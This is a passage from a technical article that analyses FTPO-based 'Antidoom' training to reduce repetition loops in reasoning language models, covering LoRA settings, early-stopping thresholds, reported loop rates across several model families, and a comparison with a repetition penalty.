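| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No tether on the targets | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Target tether eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

A margin of 16 effectively removes the cut-off, because hardly any chosen token leads by that much. The model kept training on pairs it already ranked correctly and ended up repeating single words. Without its cut-off, FTPO can therefore cause the repetition that Antidoom uses it to fix.

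Without the target tether, the chosen logits fell too. The ranking still came out right because the rejected logits fell much further. The rest of the vocabulary dropped by about 3 on average, even though its own tether was still in force, so that tether evidently can't hold the model in place alone. (The paper's text attributes a 71% loss of writing quality to this run. The figures in its table put that loss in the run with the margin of 16, and the loss here at about 42%.)

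The stronger tether kept the writing intact but prevented much of the learning. Chosen-win had reached only 74% when the training pairs ran out. The default settings are a compromise between these results that Paech and colleagues found using one model and one kind of text.

In the default run, the rejected logits moved about three times as far as the chosen ones because of the form of the loss. Every gap in a pair contains the same rejected logit, so all the chosen tokens help lower it, while each chosen logit is raised only through its own gap. FTPO therefore works mostly by making the rejected token less likely, and the alternatives need to rise only a little.

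The two runs that ruined the writing also suppressed the most phrases. A model that keeps repeating one word will rarely write "Elara", so a high suppression rate is of little use without a measure of writing quality.

### From clichés to loops

All of these tests concern phrases in fiction, where good alternatives are easier to find. Almost any name can follow "Princess", so every chosen token is a good answer. At the start of a loop, the alternatives may be no better than the rejected token, but FTPO would still make the model prefer them.

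The rejected tokens are different too. A mathematics answer doesn't need the word "Elara", so suppressing such words unsurprisingly barely changed the GSM8K score. Antidoom trains against " the", "So" and "Wait", which appear throughout a good solution. The fiction results show that the loss can change thousands of preferences while keeping a model close to its reference, but they don't measure how much reasoning suffers when those preferences involve words that reasoning depends on.

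FTPO also works mainly on surface wording, in both fiction and reasoning traces. According to the model card for the trained Gemma model, *gemma 3 12b it antislop*, the method targets overused words and phrases and does not remove stylistic or thematic slop.

The fiction results also don't rule out DPO as a remedy for repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) applies plain DPO to agents that repeat actions, using preference pairs from the agents' own runs. In one series of tests on Qwen3-8B, the loop rate was 6.5% after DPO, rose to 29.7% after further training to imitate successful solutions, and fell to 2.3% after a second round of DPO. However, repeating an action is a different failure from a doom loop in a reasoning trace, and DPO can target the error much more easily when the response is a single action.

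## Training settings, early stopping and repeated rounds

Liquid AI uses FTPO to train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and stops training while most chosen tokens still rank below the rejected token. The company found that longer training makes models worse and can create new loops.

### The LoRA adapter

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices:

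$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times n$. The number $r$ is the rank, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training adjusts $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. Raschka's *Practical Tips for Finetuning LLMs Using LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)* gives the example of a matrix with 10,000 rows and 20,000 columns, which holds 200 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it has 240,000. At ranks of 128 to 256, the adapter would have 3.8 to 7.7 million, or 2% to 4% as many numbers as the matrix.

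Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that training fewer numbers takes less memory, because training stores a gradient and running averages for every number it adjusts, often at higher precision than the weights. LoRA also suits FTPO because the loss needs the reference model's logits at every step. The Jais 3 team gets these by switching the adapter off, which avoids keeping a second copy of the model. After training, the team merges the correction into $W$, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

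Liquid AI puts adapters on all the attention and MLP projections and on the output layer. The projections are the weight matrices inside the attention mechanism and inside the blocks that process each token separately (the MLPs). Training typically lasts for at most one epoch, a single pass through the pairs. The settings of Antidoom, Jais 3 and Antislop compare as follows:

| | Antidoom | Jais 3 | Antislop, on gemma-3-12b |
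|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 128–256 | 256 | 128–512 |
| Layers trained | all, plus output layer | all, plus output layer | last five, plus output layer |
| Learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | set automatically |
| Chosen-win at which training stops | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

These ranks are high for such a narrow change. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends 256 for supervised fine-tuning on large datasets and only 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. Liquid AI reports that larger adapters do less damage, even though they can change more. Paech and colleagues also found that they could train to higher accuracy with less degradation at high rank. Neither group gives a reason or figures for different ranks.

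The formula suggests a possible explanation. At rank 1, $A$ is a single column, so the correction always pushes the matrix's output along the same line, and the input changes only the size and sign of the push. A low-rank adapter must therefore make thousands of different corrections with a few shared directions, and a push that makes "So" less likely in one context will also appear in others. A higher rank provides more directions, so the adapter can keep the corrections more separate.

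Quazim0t0 got worse results from a higher rank in models of 86 million parameters. Rank 64 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, by 12.7% and 23.9% in two cases, compared with 0.2% and 15.0% at rank 16. Quazim0t0 concludes that rank is capacity and is worth raising only when training goals compete for it, as they did when one adapter had to learn three things at once. The models were tiny and the goals went beyond reducing loops, so this is weak evidence against Liquid AI's advice, but 256 is probably too high a starting rank for models of that size.

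### Mixture-of-experts models

Two of the six Jais 3 models needed a different setup. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Jais-3-375B-A23B has 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for each token.

The Jais 3 team froze all the routed experts. In the 375-billion-parameter model, it put adapters on the attention projections, the output layer, the MLPs of the three layers without experts, and the shared expert, which processes every token. The other model, Jais-3-MoVA-36B-A4B, also has experts in its attention mechanism, where they replace the value projection in most layers, and the team froze those too.

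Freezing the routed experts lets every pair train the whole adapter. If the experts had adapters too, each would be trained on only some of the final positions that FTPO uses, because there are only about 11,000 pairs and the router spreads tokens over many experts. Those adapters would also take a lot of memory, since the experts hold most of the parameters. The drawback is that FTPO can't directly correct a bad preference inside a routed expert and has to compensate for it elsewhere. Looping fell about sevenfold and threefold in the two mixture-of-experts models, compared with at least tenfold in the four dense ones, but the frozen experts are only one possible reason for the difference.

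### What chosen-win measures

Chosen-win tracks how far training has reversed the model's preferences. Liquid AI defines it as the proportion of samples in which chosen tokens beat the rejected token. The Jais 3 team works out the fraction of each pair's chosen tokens that beat the rejected token, then averages over the $N$ pairs:

$$\text{chosen-win} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\mathbf{1}[z_c > z_{r_i}]$$

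The bracket counts 1 if the chosen token has the higher logit and 0 if not. Suppose there are four pairs with four chosen tokens each, and the number of winners is 4, 2, 0 and 0. The Jais 3 formula gives (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375. Liquid AI's wording leaves open how many chosen tokens must win for a sample to count. If one is enough, the result is 0.5, and if all must win, it is 0.25. A threshold of 0.35 would stop training in two of these three cases. (Liquid AI's code may well compute the same average as the Jais 3 formula.)

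The measure starts near zero because the model wrote the rejected token at low temperature, so that token was usually its first choice. Dasilva's *Qwen3-14B-antidoom-W4A16-GPTQ-g32-DSpark* describes a run on Qwen3-14B in which the measure rose from 5% to 45%.

A final average of 0.35 could mean that anywhere from 35% to 100% of the positions are fixed for greedy decoding. Under the Jais 3 formula, a pair with 20 chosen tokens contributes 0.35 when seven of them outrank the rejected token, but greedy decoding avoids the rejected token if even one does. The true share is likely to be nearer 35% if many pairs have only one or two chosen tokens.

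Chosen-win also doesn't measure progress short of a win. If training cuts the rejected token's lead over a single alternative from 3 to 0.5, the pair still counts as zero. But at a temperature of 0.6, the alternative's chance of being sampled over the rejected token has risen from 0.7% to 30%.

### Why training stops at 0.35

Liquid AI says stopping at 0.35 typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2% with minimal degradation. Training for longer tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. The company doesn't publish loop rates or benchmark scores for the longer runs, so it is unclear how quickly these problems appear.

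The threshold doesn't have to be exact. According to the Jais 3 team, Liquid AI elsewhere recommends starting from 0.4 and reports strong reductions at values between 0.15 and 0.3. SourcePulse lists the threshold, the learning rate and the number of training examples as the settings to tune to avoid overtraining.

The measurement is also noisy. The Jais 3 team averaged chosen-win over each block of five steps and stopped training the first time the average reached 0.35. With 16 pairs per step, each average covers 80 pairs and has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

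FTPO can overtrain a model even though its loss switches off for chosen tokens that lead by the full margin. The remaining pairs tend to be those where the rejected token started furthest ahead, and reversing them takes larger changes to weights that the model uses everywhere. In every run, the Jais 3 team saw the tether terms grow steadily until training stopped.

Quazim0t0's experiments show what the damage can look like. One of the 86-million-parameter models looped in 64% of its responses under greedy decoding. Quazim0t0 trained it with FTPO at three strengths of the tether and also measured grounding, a score for how well the model reuses relevant material from its context:

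| Tether strength | Loop rate | Grounding | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 0.076 | – |
| 3.0 | 52% | 0.075 | −0.1% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 0.010 | +5.8% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.000 | +15.4% |

The more loops the training removed, the less the model could reuse its context. Copying a name or a number from earlier in a text is also a kind of repetition, so a crude correction suppresses it along with the loops. Antidoom's default tether strength for tokens outside the pair is 0.4, the most damaging value tested here. However, this was a base model about a thirtieth the size of the smallest one in Liquid AI's post, and it looped much more often before training.

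### The contrast with Antislop

On fiction, FTPO tolerated a chosen-win of nearly 1.0. For ordinary use, Paech suggests stopping training between 0.8 and 0.9, or lower for models that degrade easily. According to the published configuration, which stops at 0.85, a model trained to anything higher may be overtrained.

The most likely reason for the difference is which tokens are rejected, though no experiment isolates the cause. "Wait" and "So" matter far more to reasoning than "Elara" does to a story. Another possible reason is how much of the model is trained. Antislop's recipe trains only the last five layers and the output layer, which Paech says keeps the model's behaviour close to the original, while Antidoom trains every layer. For a minimal change, Paech suggests training only the output layer.

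The two projects also looked for different kinds of damage. A grader reading a thousand-word story might not notice a slight new tendency to repeat, but that tendency has many more chances to start a loop in a 20,000-token reasoning trace.

### Why a second round can help

Liquid AI sometimes runs more than one round of Antidoom, because demoting a token shifts probability to the alternatives, and some of those can start loops elsewhere. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, training might replace "So" with "Then", and the model might repeat "Then the count is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46" instead.

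A first loop can also hide a later one. Suppose a hard problem makes a model loop 80% of the time at one step, and half of the responses that get past it loop at a later step. The second loop will appear in only 10% of all responses. If training removes the first loop completely, the second will appear in 50%.

The original pairs can't fix either kind of loop, because they record what the old model wrote. The developer has to collect new pairs from new responses by the changed model. Antislop deals with a similar problem before training starts. Its pipeline bans the first set of clichés during generation, checks what the model writes instead, and adds any new clichés to the list.

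Liquid AI does not report loop rates for each round, so it is hard to judge how much extra rounds help. Extra rounds also add training. jiguack compared a three-stage chain with single passes over the same pairs and attributed the chain's apparent advantage to its greater total amount of training. If the developer merges the adapter after each round, the merged model becomes the new reference. The tether then holds the model close to the previous round's result, so small drifts can add up to a large one.

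Quazim0t0 repeated FTPO training on the small model until its loop rate fell to 10%. At a tether strength of 1.0, grounding dropped to 0.004, about as low as after a single run with the loosest tether. Testing the model's other abilities as well as its loop rate after every round is therefore a sensible precaution.

### What a round costs

For the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint, collecting pairs took an hour on eight AMD MI325 GPUs and training took one to two hours on one GPU, for a total of nine or ten GPU-hours. Most of that time goes to generating responses, because training needs at most a few thousand short steps and often stops early. In Jais 3, a full pass over one model's pairs would cover at most 69 million tokens, compared with about 41 billion in the supervised fine-tuning just before it.

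A second round takes longer because the trained model loops less often, and responses without a loop yield no pairs. Collecting 20,000 pairs takes roughly 200,000 responses at the checkpoint's original loop rate of 10.2%. At the 1.4% it reached after training, it would take about 1.4 million responses and seven hours on the same hardware, if the mining prompts cause loops at about that rate. The real time might be somewhat shorter, because responses that finish normally use fewer tokens than ones that loop to the limit.

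Dasilva had the same problem in a first round with Qwen3-14B, which looped in only about 0.8% of low-temperature responses. Five hours of generation on one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, produced 58 pairs, even though Dasilva had kept only the prompts most likely to cause loops. At that pace, 20,000 pairs would take about ten weeks.

Dasilva trained on the 58 pairs anyway and reached a chosen-win of 0.4 after almost four epochs. On held-out prompts, loops fell from 21 to 8 in 2,039 responses, so a small set can still help a model that seldom loops. But chosen-win is a weaker guide in a run like this, because the model may have memorised the pairs by the fourth pass. During a first epoch, every batch consists of pairs the model has not yet trained on, so a rising score shows that the new preferences carry over to new contexts.

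## What Liquid AI measured

Liquid AI tested Antidoom on the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint and on Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with a reputation for repetition. Before and after training, it gave each model a mix of prompts that need a lot of reasoning and counted the responses that fell into repetition. It also ran benchmarks at several temperatures, and the results led it to question a common belief about how to run reasoning models.

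### The loop rates

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Drop in percentage points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early checkpoint | 10.2% | 1.4% | 8.8 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, greedy decoding | 22.9% | 1% | 21.9 | 96% |

In the first row, the rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. That is a drop of about nine percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about 86%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 102 would have looped before training and 14 afterwards.

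The advertised "up to 90%" is close to the average of the two reductions, 91%, although "up to" normally refers to the best result.

The two rows are not strictly comparable. Liquid AI says the Qwen figures come from greedy decoding, where loops are most common, but gives no temperature for the checkpoint's headline rates. Some of the difference between 10.2% and 22.9% may therefore come from the decoding settings.

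For an agent, even a small loop rate adds up. Suppose each step of a 20-step task had the checkpoint's loop rate. The chance of finishing without a loop would be 0.898^20, or about 12%, before training and 0.986^20, or about 75%, afterwards. (Liquid AI measured these rates on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Most steps in a real task are easier, so both chances should be higher.)

Looping responses also use a disproportionate share of computation, because each one runs to the output limit. If an ordinary response takes 5,000 tokens and a looping one takes 32,768, looping responses account for about 43% of all tokens when 10.2% of responses loop, and about 9% when 1.4% do.

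Liquid AI doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of responses behind these rates. With 1,000 responses per test, the 95% interval would run from about 8.5% to 12.2% for the checkpoint before training and from 0.8% to 2.3% afterwards. Even with a few hundred responses, chance would be unlikely to explain a drop that large. But with 1,000 responses, the interval for Qwen's final rate would be 0.5% to 1.8%, so it would be unclear which model ended up looping less.

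Liquid AI also doesn't state in the post whether the test prompts were separate from the training prompts, or which detector counted the loops. If it was the same detector Liquid AI used to build the training pairs, the final rates are probably too low, because they leave out the loops that detector misses.

### Scores at different temperatures

Before training, the checkpoint looped less and scored higher on benchmarks as the temperature rose. After training, its scores were substantially higher, and it did best near greedy decoding and worse at temperature 1.0. Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern with a larger improvement, most of it at low temperatures. Liquid AI presents the scores in charts and gives no figures in the text of the post.

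Liquid AI suggests that much of the benefit of a higher temperature in reasoning models comes from avoiding loops. Many people who work with these models believe the benefit comes from exploring more possible solutions. In Liquid AI's account, a higher temperature helps the model escape loops but also makes it pick worse tokens. Antidoom removes most of the loops, so a higher temperature then mainly makes the token choices worse.

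A simple formula shows how this could work. Let $L(T)$ be the loop rate at temperature $T$, and $A(T)$ the accuracy of responses that don't loop. If a looping response scores zero, the benchmark score is

$$S(T) = \bigl(1-L(T)\bigr)\,A(T)$$

The following figures are invented. Accuracy without loops is the same before and after training, and only the loop rate changes:

| Temperature | Accuracy without loops | Loop rate before | Score before | Loop rate after | Score after |
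|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 45.0% | 2% | 58.8% |
| 0.67 | 58% | 12% | 51.0% | 1% | 57.4% |
| 1.0 | 53% | 3% | 51.4% | 1% | 52.5% |

Before training, the model scores highest at temperature 1.0, even though it reasons worst there. After training, it scores highest at temperature 0. The scores from before training, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that randomness helps the model reason.

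The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the theory of Pipis and colleagues, in which a low temperature helps a model that has learned the right step and hurts one that hasn't. But Liquid AI tried only two models, both small and prone to looping, so loops were bound to affect their scores a lot. Liquid AI limits the conclusion to the models it tested. A higher temperature does not reduce looping in every model. In the LoopBench tests, Phi-4-reasoning produced more numerical loops as the temperature rose.

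A good test would use a model that seldom loops without special training, such as Qwen3-14B, which looped in about 0.8% of Dasilva's low-temperature responses. If Liquid AI is right, such a model should already score best near greedy decoding. That result would also rule out the possibility that Antidoom itself creates the new pattern. Antidoom's training pairs come from low-temperature responses, so it may improve the model most at low temperatures.

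Randomness can also help when a model gets several attempts at a problem, a benefit that a score for single responses doesn't capture. If a model solves a problem half the time at temperature 1.0, it has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, so the extra attempts are useless. Sampling many answers and checking them, or training a model by reinforcement learning, therefore still requires some randomness even if no response loops.

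### Whether fewer loops explain the whole gain

Liquid AI attributes the higher scores "entirely" to the reduction in looping. It argues that the training pairs contain no correct answers and add no knowledge of mathematics or code, so the model could already solve the extra problems but had been getting stuck in loops before it reached the answers. The gains were largest at low temperatures, where loops had been most common, which supports this explanation.

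This is good evidence that loops explain much of the gain, but "entirely" is a stronger claim. Training can change how well a model reasons without teaching it any facts. FTPO changes how likely the model is to write words such as "Wait" and "So", and the effect may spread to responses that would never have looped. If the model rechecks its answers less, it might abandon fewer correct ones or finish within its token limit more often. Either change would raise scores without preventing any loops. Less checking could also lower scores, and the gain from fewer loops could hide that loss.

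The size of the gain offers a rough check. If training only prevents loops, the score can rise by at most the drop in the loop rate:

$$\text{gain} = (L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}})\times a$$

Here $a$ is the share of rescued responses that reach the right answer. If the benchmarks cause loops as often as the test prompts do, the gain can be at most 8.8 points for the checkpoint and 21.9 for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. The real gain should be well below that, because models tend to loop on hard problems, which they often get wrong anyway. If a third of the rescued responses were correct, the gains would be about 3 and 7 points. Any gain above the limit would have to come from something other than the rescued responses.

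Scores at temperature 1.0 would also be informative. Loops are rarest there, so the trained and untrained models should score almost the same if loops are the only difference between them. A clear gap in either direction would suggest that training had changed something else.

The most direct evidence would be scores on problems where the original model never looped. The choice of problems matters, because simply comparing all the responses that finish can mislead. Suppose that the original model loops on 10 of 100 problems and answers 54 of the other 90 correctly. After training, it finishes 9 of the 10 and gets 3 of those right, while the other 90 results stay the same:

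| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that finish | 90 | 99 |
| Correct answers | 54 | 57 |
| Accuracy of finished responses | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| Correct on the 90 problems that never looped | 54 | 54 |

The accuracy of finished responses falls by more than two points, although the model has not become worse at anything. The average drops because the model now finishes some hard problems that used to end in loops. Choosing the set of 90 problems in advance avoids this effect. Above temperature 0, the tester would need several responses per problem, since a single response can avoid a loop by luck.

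Another approach is to rerun the original model's looping responses until each one finishes. If the original model's score then matches the trained model's, preventing loops is enough to explain the gain. Liquid AI reports none of these comparisons in its post, though it could probably calculate most of them from responses it already has.

### What the post leaves out

Liquid AI's post doesn't compare Antidoom with alternatives on the same model, which would help developers decide whether to use it. Liquid AI criticises the repetition penalty and calls reinforcement learning costly, but doesn't report how the checkpoint or Qwen3.5-4B performed with either. It also doesn't report a run with DPO on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much FTPO's loss contributes at Antidoom's early stopping point. The company's January results for DPO and RLVR come from a different model. Even a mild repetition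 penalty would be a useful baseline because it takes one line of code to set.

The evidence for "minimal disruption" is also thin. Liquid AI supports the claim with higher benchmark scores, but on benchmarks where a model used to loop, recovered answers can outweigh lost ones and hide the damage. Short tasks that rarely cause loops, such as factual questions, translation or following formatting instructions, would be a better test. This is worth checking because the MMLU score of gemma-3-12b fell by about three points in one of the Antislop runs.

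Liquid AI also claims that training leaves the probabilities of the tokens it doesn't target largely unchanged. Unlike the Antislop paper, the Antidoom post doesn't report how far the logits moved from the reference model's. The most useful measurement would cover ordinary text, including positions where "Wait" or "So" is the right word.

The post reports no separate results for languages other than English or for very long contexts. Both matter for the finished LFM2.5-2.6B, which supports 16 languages and a context of 131,072 tokens, according to Liquid AI's model card. Words that start loops in English may have no exact equivalent in Japanese or Arabic. An agent's long context can contain several nearly identical copies of a file, which might encourage repetition in a way that a mathematics problem does not.

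### Antidoom and the released models

In the post's conclusion, Liquid AI reports that Antidoom almost eliminated loops in "internal Liquid LFM checkpoints". The plural suggests that Liquid AI ran more tests than the one it gives figures for. It does not say that any of these checkpoints became a released model.

In its August announcement, Liquid AI describes four stages that the finished LFM2.5-2.6B went through after pre-training and mid-training. The company first fine-tuned the model on example responses. It then trained a separate specialist from that model for each domain, such as mathematics, code or tool use. Next, the main model wrote its own responses and the specialists gave it feedback on every token. Finally, the company used reinforcement learning to train it to complete tasks as an agent. Neither Antidoom nor FTPO appears in this account, in the model card, or in the article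 Hugging Face published for the release.

The later announcements also list no separate Antidoom stage. Liquid AI lists five stages for LFM2.5-24B-A2B, the same as before except that the specialists' feedback is split into two. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of the new text model on 1.75 trillion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning across many domains, with a length penalty in the reward to keep answers concise.

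This doesn't prove that Liquid AI left Antidoom out. A product announcement might omit a few hours of repair work between two major stages. By contrast, *Jais 3* lists FTPO as a separate stage for all six models. But other parts of Liquid AI's training could also have reduced loops, so the finished model's behaviour isn't evidence for Antidoom. For example, during the specialists' feedback, the model learns from text it wrote itself, which could include loops.

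Some signs suggest that the finished model seldom loops under greedy decoding. Liquid AI ran the model at temperature 0 on two agent benchmarks in the August announcement, τ³-Bench and Claw-Eval. On the same tests, the company ran the Qwen models at their recommended temperature of 0.6 because greedy decoding made them loop and lowered their scores. The model card also recommends a temperature of 0.1 for LFM2.5-2.6B, which fits the finding that a model without loops does best near greedy decoding.

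However, the card pairs that temperature with a repetition penalty of 1.1. The Hugging Face sample code uses 1.05, and a value of 1 means no penalty. In the earlier example of the program that adds up numbers, the card's penalty would lower the probability of the correct variable, "total", from 82% to 60%. Liquid AI does not explain why it recommends the penalty, which may only be a precaution.

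## What happened when others used the method

Liquid AI tested Antidoom on two small models and did not compare it with a repetition penalty. Other developers have since applied it to models from 86 million to 375 billion parameters, and one of them made that comparison. Loops became rarer in every case, but the size of the reduction and the side effects varied widely.

### The Jais 3 models

The largest test so far is in *Jais 3*, where a team led by the Institute of Foundation Models trained six models with the same objective and nearly the same settings. The team measured looping on 3,061 prompts, mostly programming tasks, mathematics problems and conversations with chatbots. None of them had the same text or source entry as a prompt used to collect training pairs. Each model answered every prompt once at each of the temperatures 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with up to 22,000 tokens per response.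 The resulting 9,183 responses per checkpoint were enough to estimate each loop rate to within one percentage point.

The team tested the checkpoint from each stage of training. The first column of rates below comes from the end of continual pretraining, in which the models learned from large amounts of Arabic and English text.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After FTPO | After RLVR | Cut by FTPO |
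|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 94% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 89% |
| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 94% |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 86% |
| 375B (mixture of experts) | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 65% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 91% |

The average 91% reduction in looping is close to what Liquid AI reported for its own two models. Before FTPO, the smallest model looped almost six times as often as the largest. Afterwards, the largest looped the most, but its rate was below 2%.

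In the Antislop experiments, FTPO worked poorly on Llama-3.3-70B unless only the last layer was trained, which left some doubt about using it on large models. The 375-billion-parameter model is more than five times as large, and the team trained adapters throughout its attention layers but did not report similar trouble.

Every model in the table looped before supervised fine-tuning and looped more after it. This suggests that fine-tuning worsened an existing fault, although the team describes fine-tuning as introducing it. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other models, and about half of the response tokens in the pool are in reasoning traces. Pipis and colleagues would expect a student model that imitates such traces imperfectly to loop more, but the Jais 3 experiments don't isolate the cause.

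The training pairs contain no context longer than 6,000 tokens, so it was unclear whether the correction would carry over to loops that start later in a response. In this test, which had a limit of 22,000 tokens, fewer than 2% of the trained models' responses contained a loop at any position. Either the correction carried over or late loops were rare to begin with.

### Loops at different temperatures

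Before FTPO, the Jais 3 models looped most at the lowest temperature. Afterwards, their looping rate rose slightly with temperature. The 7B model's rate fell by 94% at temperature 0.1, from 18.8% to 1.1%, and by 75% at 0.6, from 7.7% to 1.9%.

The 375B model shows a similar difference. At temperature 0.1, its rate fell by 77%, from 7.0% to 1.6%. The published averages imply that at the other two temperatures together, it fell by only about 55%, from about 4.6% to 2%. The team had collected its training pairs at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.4, so FTPO may work best at those temperatures. At higher temperatures, the model may also sometimes sample an unlikely token that leads it into a loop it would otherwise have avoided.

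The team calls these temperatures a stress test and recommends running the finished models at 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English. At those settings, the models would probably have looped less even before FTPO training, so the benefit to an ordinary user is likely to be smaller than the table suggests. The team does not report loop rates at the recommended temperatures.

FTPO raised the 7B model's average on Arabic benchmarks by about two points. Fewer loops could explain the gain. At temperature 0.6, the loop rate fell by about six points, so the average would rise by two if the model looped equally often on the benchmarks and a third of the responses that no longer looped were correct. The gain also suggests that the correction works in Arabic, although most of the datasets behind the mining prompts are in English.

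The team does not report the same comparison for the other five models, so it is unclear whether FTPO harmed any of them. The 375B model, at least, can't have lost much in mathematics and code, because after FTPO it scored between 94.6 and 97.5 on two editions of the AIME and two programming benchmarks.

### How far to trust the low rates

The main weakness of the Jais 3 results is that the team counted loops with the same detector that had found the training pairs. If training taught the models to vary their wording slightly or to repeat in longer cycles, the detector would miss those loops and the measured rate would fall even though the models were still looping. Lazaridis and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen3.5-4B. The number of Jais 3 responses that reached 22,000 tokens would be a useful check, but the team reported only the detector's count.

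Hidden loops probably don't explain most of the improvement. A model that had switched to undetectable loops would still fail to answer, but the 7B model's benchmark scores went up. The true loop rates after training could well be higher than 1.2%, though.

RLVR then halved the average loop rate again, to 0.6%. Several of its rewards discourage repetition. On instruction-following tasks, the reward drops by up to 0.4 for repetitive answers and is capped at −0.5 in the worst cases. In mathematics and code, a response that reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens gets no reward. Loop rates fell even though RLVR also made the models more certain of their next tokens, which on its own might have encouraged loops, as a lower temperature does.

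Every RLVR run started from a checkpoint already trained with FTPO, so the results don't show what RLVR would have achieved alone or whether the finished models needed FTPO. In Liquid AI's January model, RLVR removed 92% of the loops that remained after DPO, so RLVR alone might have removed many of the loops in these models too. Running RLVR directly from the fine-tuned checkpoint would answer both questions. The team has released that checkpoint for every model, along with its reinforcement learning code, so another group with enough computing power could do this.

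### K2 Horizon, and whether the repair lasts

The Jais 3 models were adapted from K2 Horizon, an earlier model family from the same institute, so the two projects are not independent tests of the method. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the family's technical report, describes a short FTPO stage for the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters. As in Antidoom, the training pairs came from the models' own looping responses. The stage removed almost all runaway responses and left scores on standard benchmarks unchanged.

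The largest gains came on agent tasks such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model works in a live terminal over dozens of turns and one runaway response can stall the whole attempt. But *K2-Horizon* gives neither loop rates nor scores from before and after the stage, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Together, the two reports suggest that later training can bring loops back after FTPO. The Jais 3 models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters started from finished K2 Horizon models, which had already undergone FTPO. After the main stage of continual pretraining, the detector found loops in 10.3% and 9.4% of their responses, compared with 2.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which had never undergone FTPO.

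The loops could have returned during that pretraining, which covered about 200 billion tokens. They could also have returned earlier, during a long round of supervised fine-tuning that K2 Horizon's developers gave the same two models, but the report does not make clear whether that round came before or after FTPO. Without a loop rate for the finished K2 Horizon models, the return of the loops remains an inference, but a rate near 10% is otherwise hard to reconcile with the near-total removal that *K2-Horizon* describes.

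RLVR did not bring the loops back in Jais 3, but it changed the model much less than pretraining did. It used 800 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the pretraining of these two models used about 10,000 updates at 30 or 40 times that rate. A developer should therefore run FTPO after any heavy training, and check the loop rate again if more training follows.

*K2-Horizon* also describes loops in the largest model that stretch over several turns. The agent sent interrupt or exit commands to the terminal for five or more turns in a row, often repeating the same batch. Before post-training, this happened in 12.9% of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Reinforcement learning changed the form of these loops without making them rarer, and they disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. Antidoom's detector checks one response at a time, so it would miss such a loop if each response looked normal.

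### An adapter compared with a repetition penalty

jiguack trained LoRA adapters for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and made the comparison that is missing from Liquid AI's post. This is one small team's work on a compressed model. Most of the model's weights take up about four bits each, and the software keeps only part of the key-value cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier tokens. The test used 153 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. None of these 153 problems had been used to create training pairs.

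jiguack trained three adapters on the same 5,361 pairs. The adapter called run9 went through three stages of training, on short loops, on jumps back to earlier reasoning, and on repeated self-checking. The other two, combined-v2 and combined-v2b, learned from all the pairs together and stopped at a chosen-win of 0.6 and 0.8. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the results were as follows:

| Set-up | Loop rate | Accuracy |
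|---|---|---|
| Untrained, compressed cache | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Untrained, full cache | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Untrained, full cache, repetition penalty of 1.10 | 12.4% | 63.4% |
| run9, compressed cache | 19.6% | 68.0% |
| combined-v2, compressed cache | 26.8% | 68.0% |
| combined-v2b, compressed cache | 19.6% | 67.3% |
| Adapter and penalty, compressed cache | 7.2% | 69.9% |

The penalty removed more loops than any adapter, but the adapters gave more correct answers. The penalty corrected 21 wrong answers and made 10 correct ones wrong, while one adapter corrected 26 and made 5 wrong. jiguack's explanation is that the penalty can stop the model from stating its conclusion. This is plausible because a conclusion mostly reuses words and numbers from the working just before it.

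The penalty does better here than the earlier discussion of its formula would suggest. In jiguack's recommended settings, it applies only to the latest 256 tokens. Common words that appeared only before that keep their scores, so the effect is less like a general rise in temperature.

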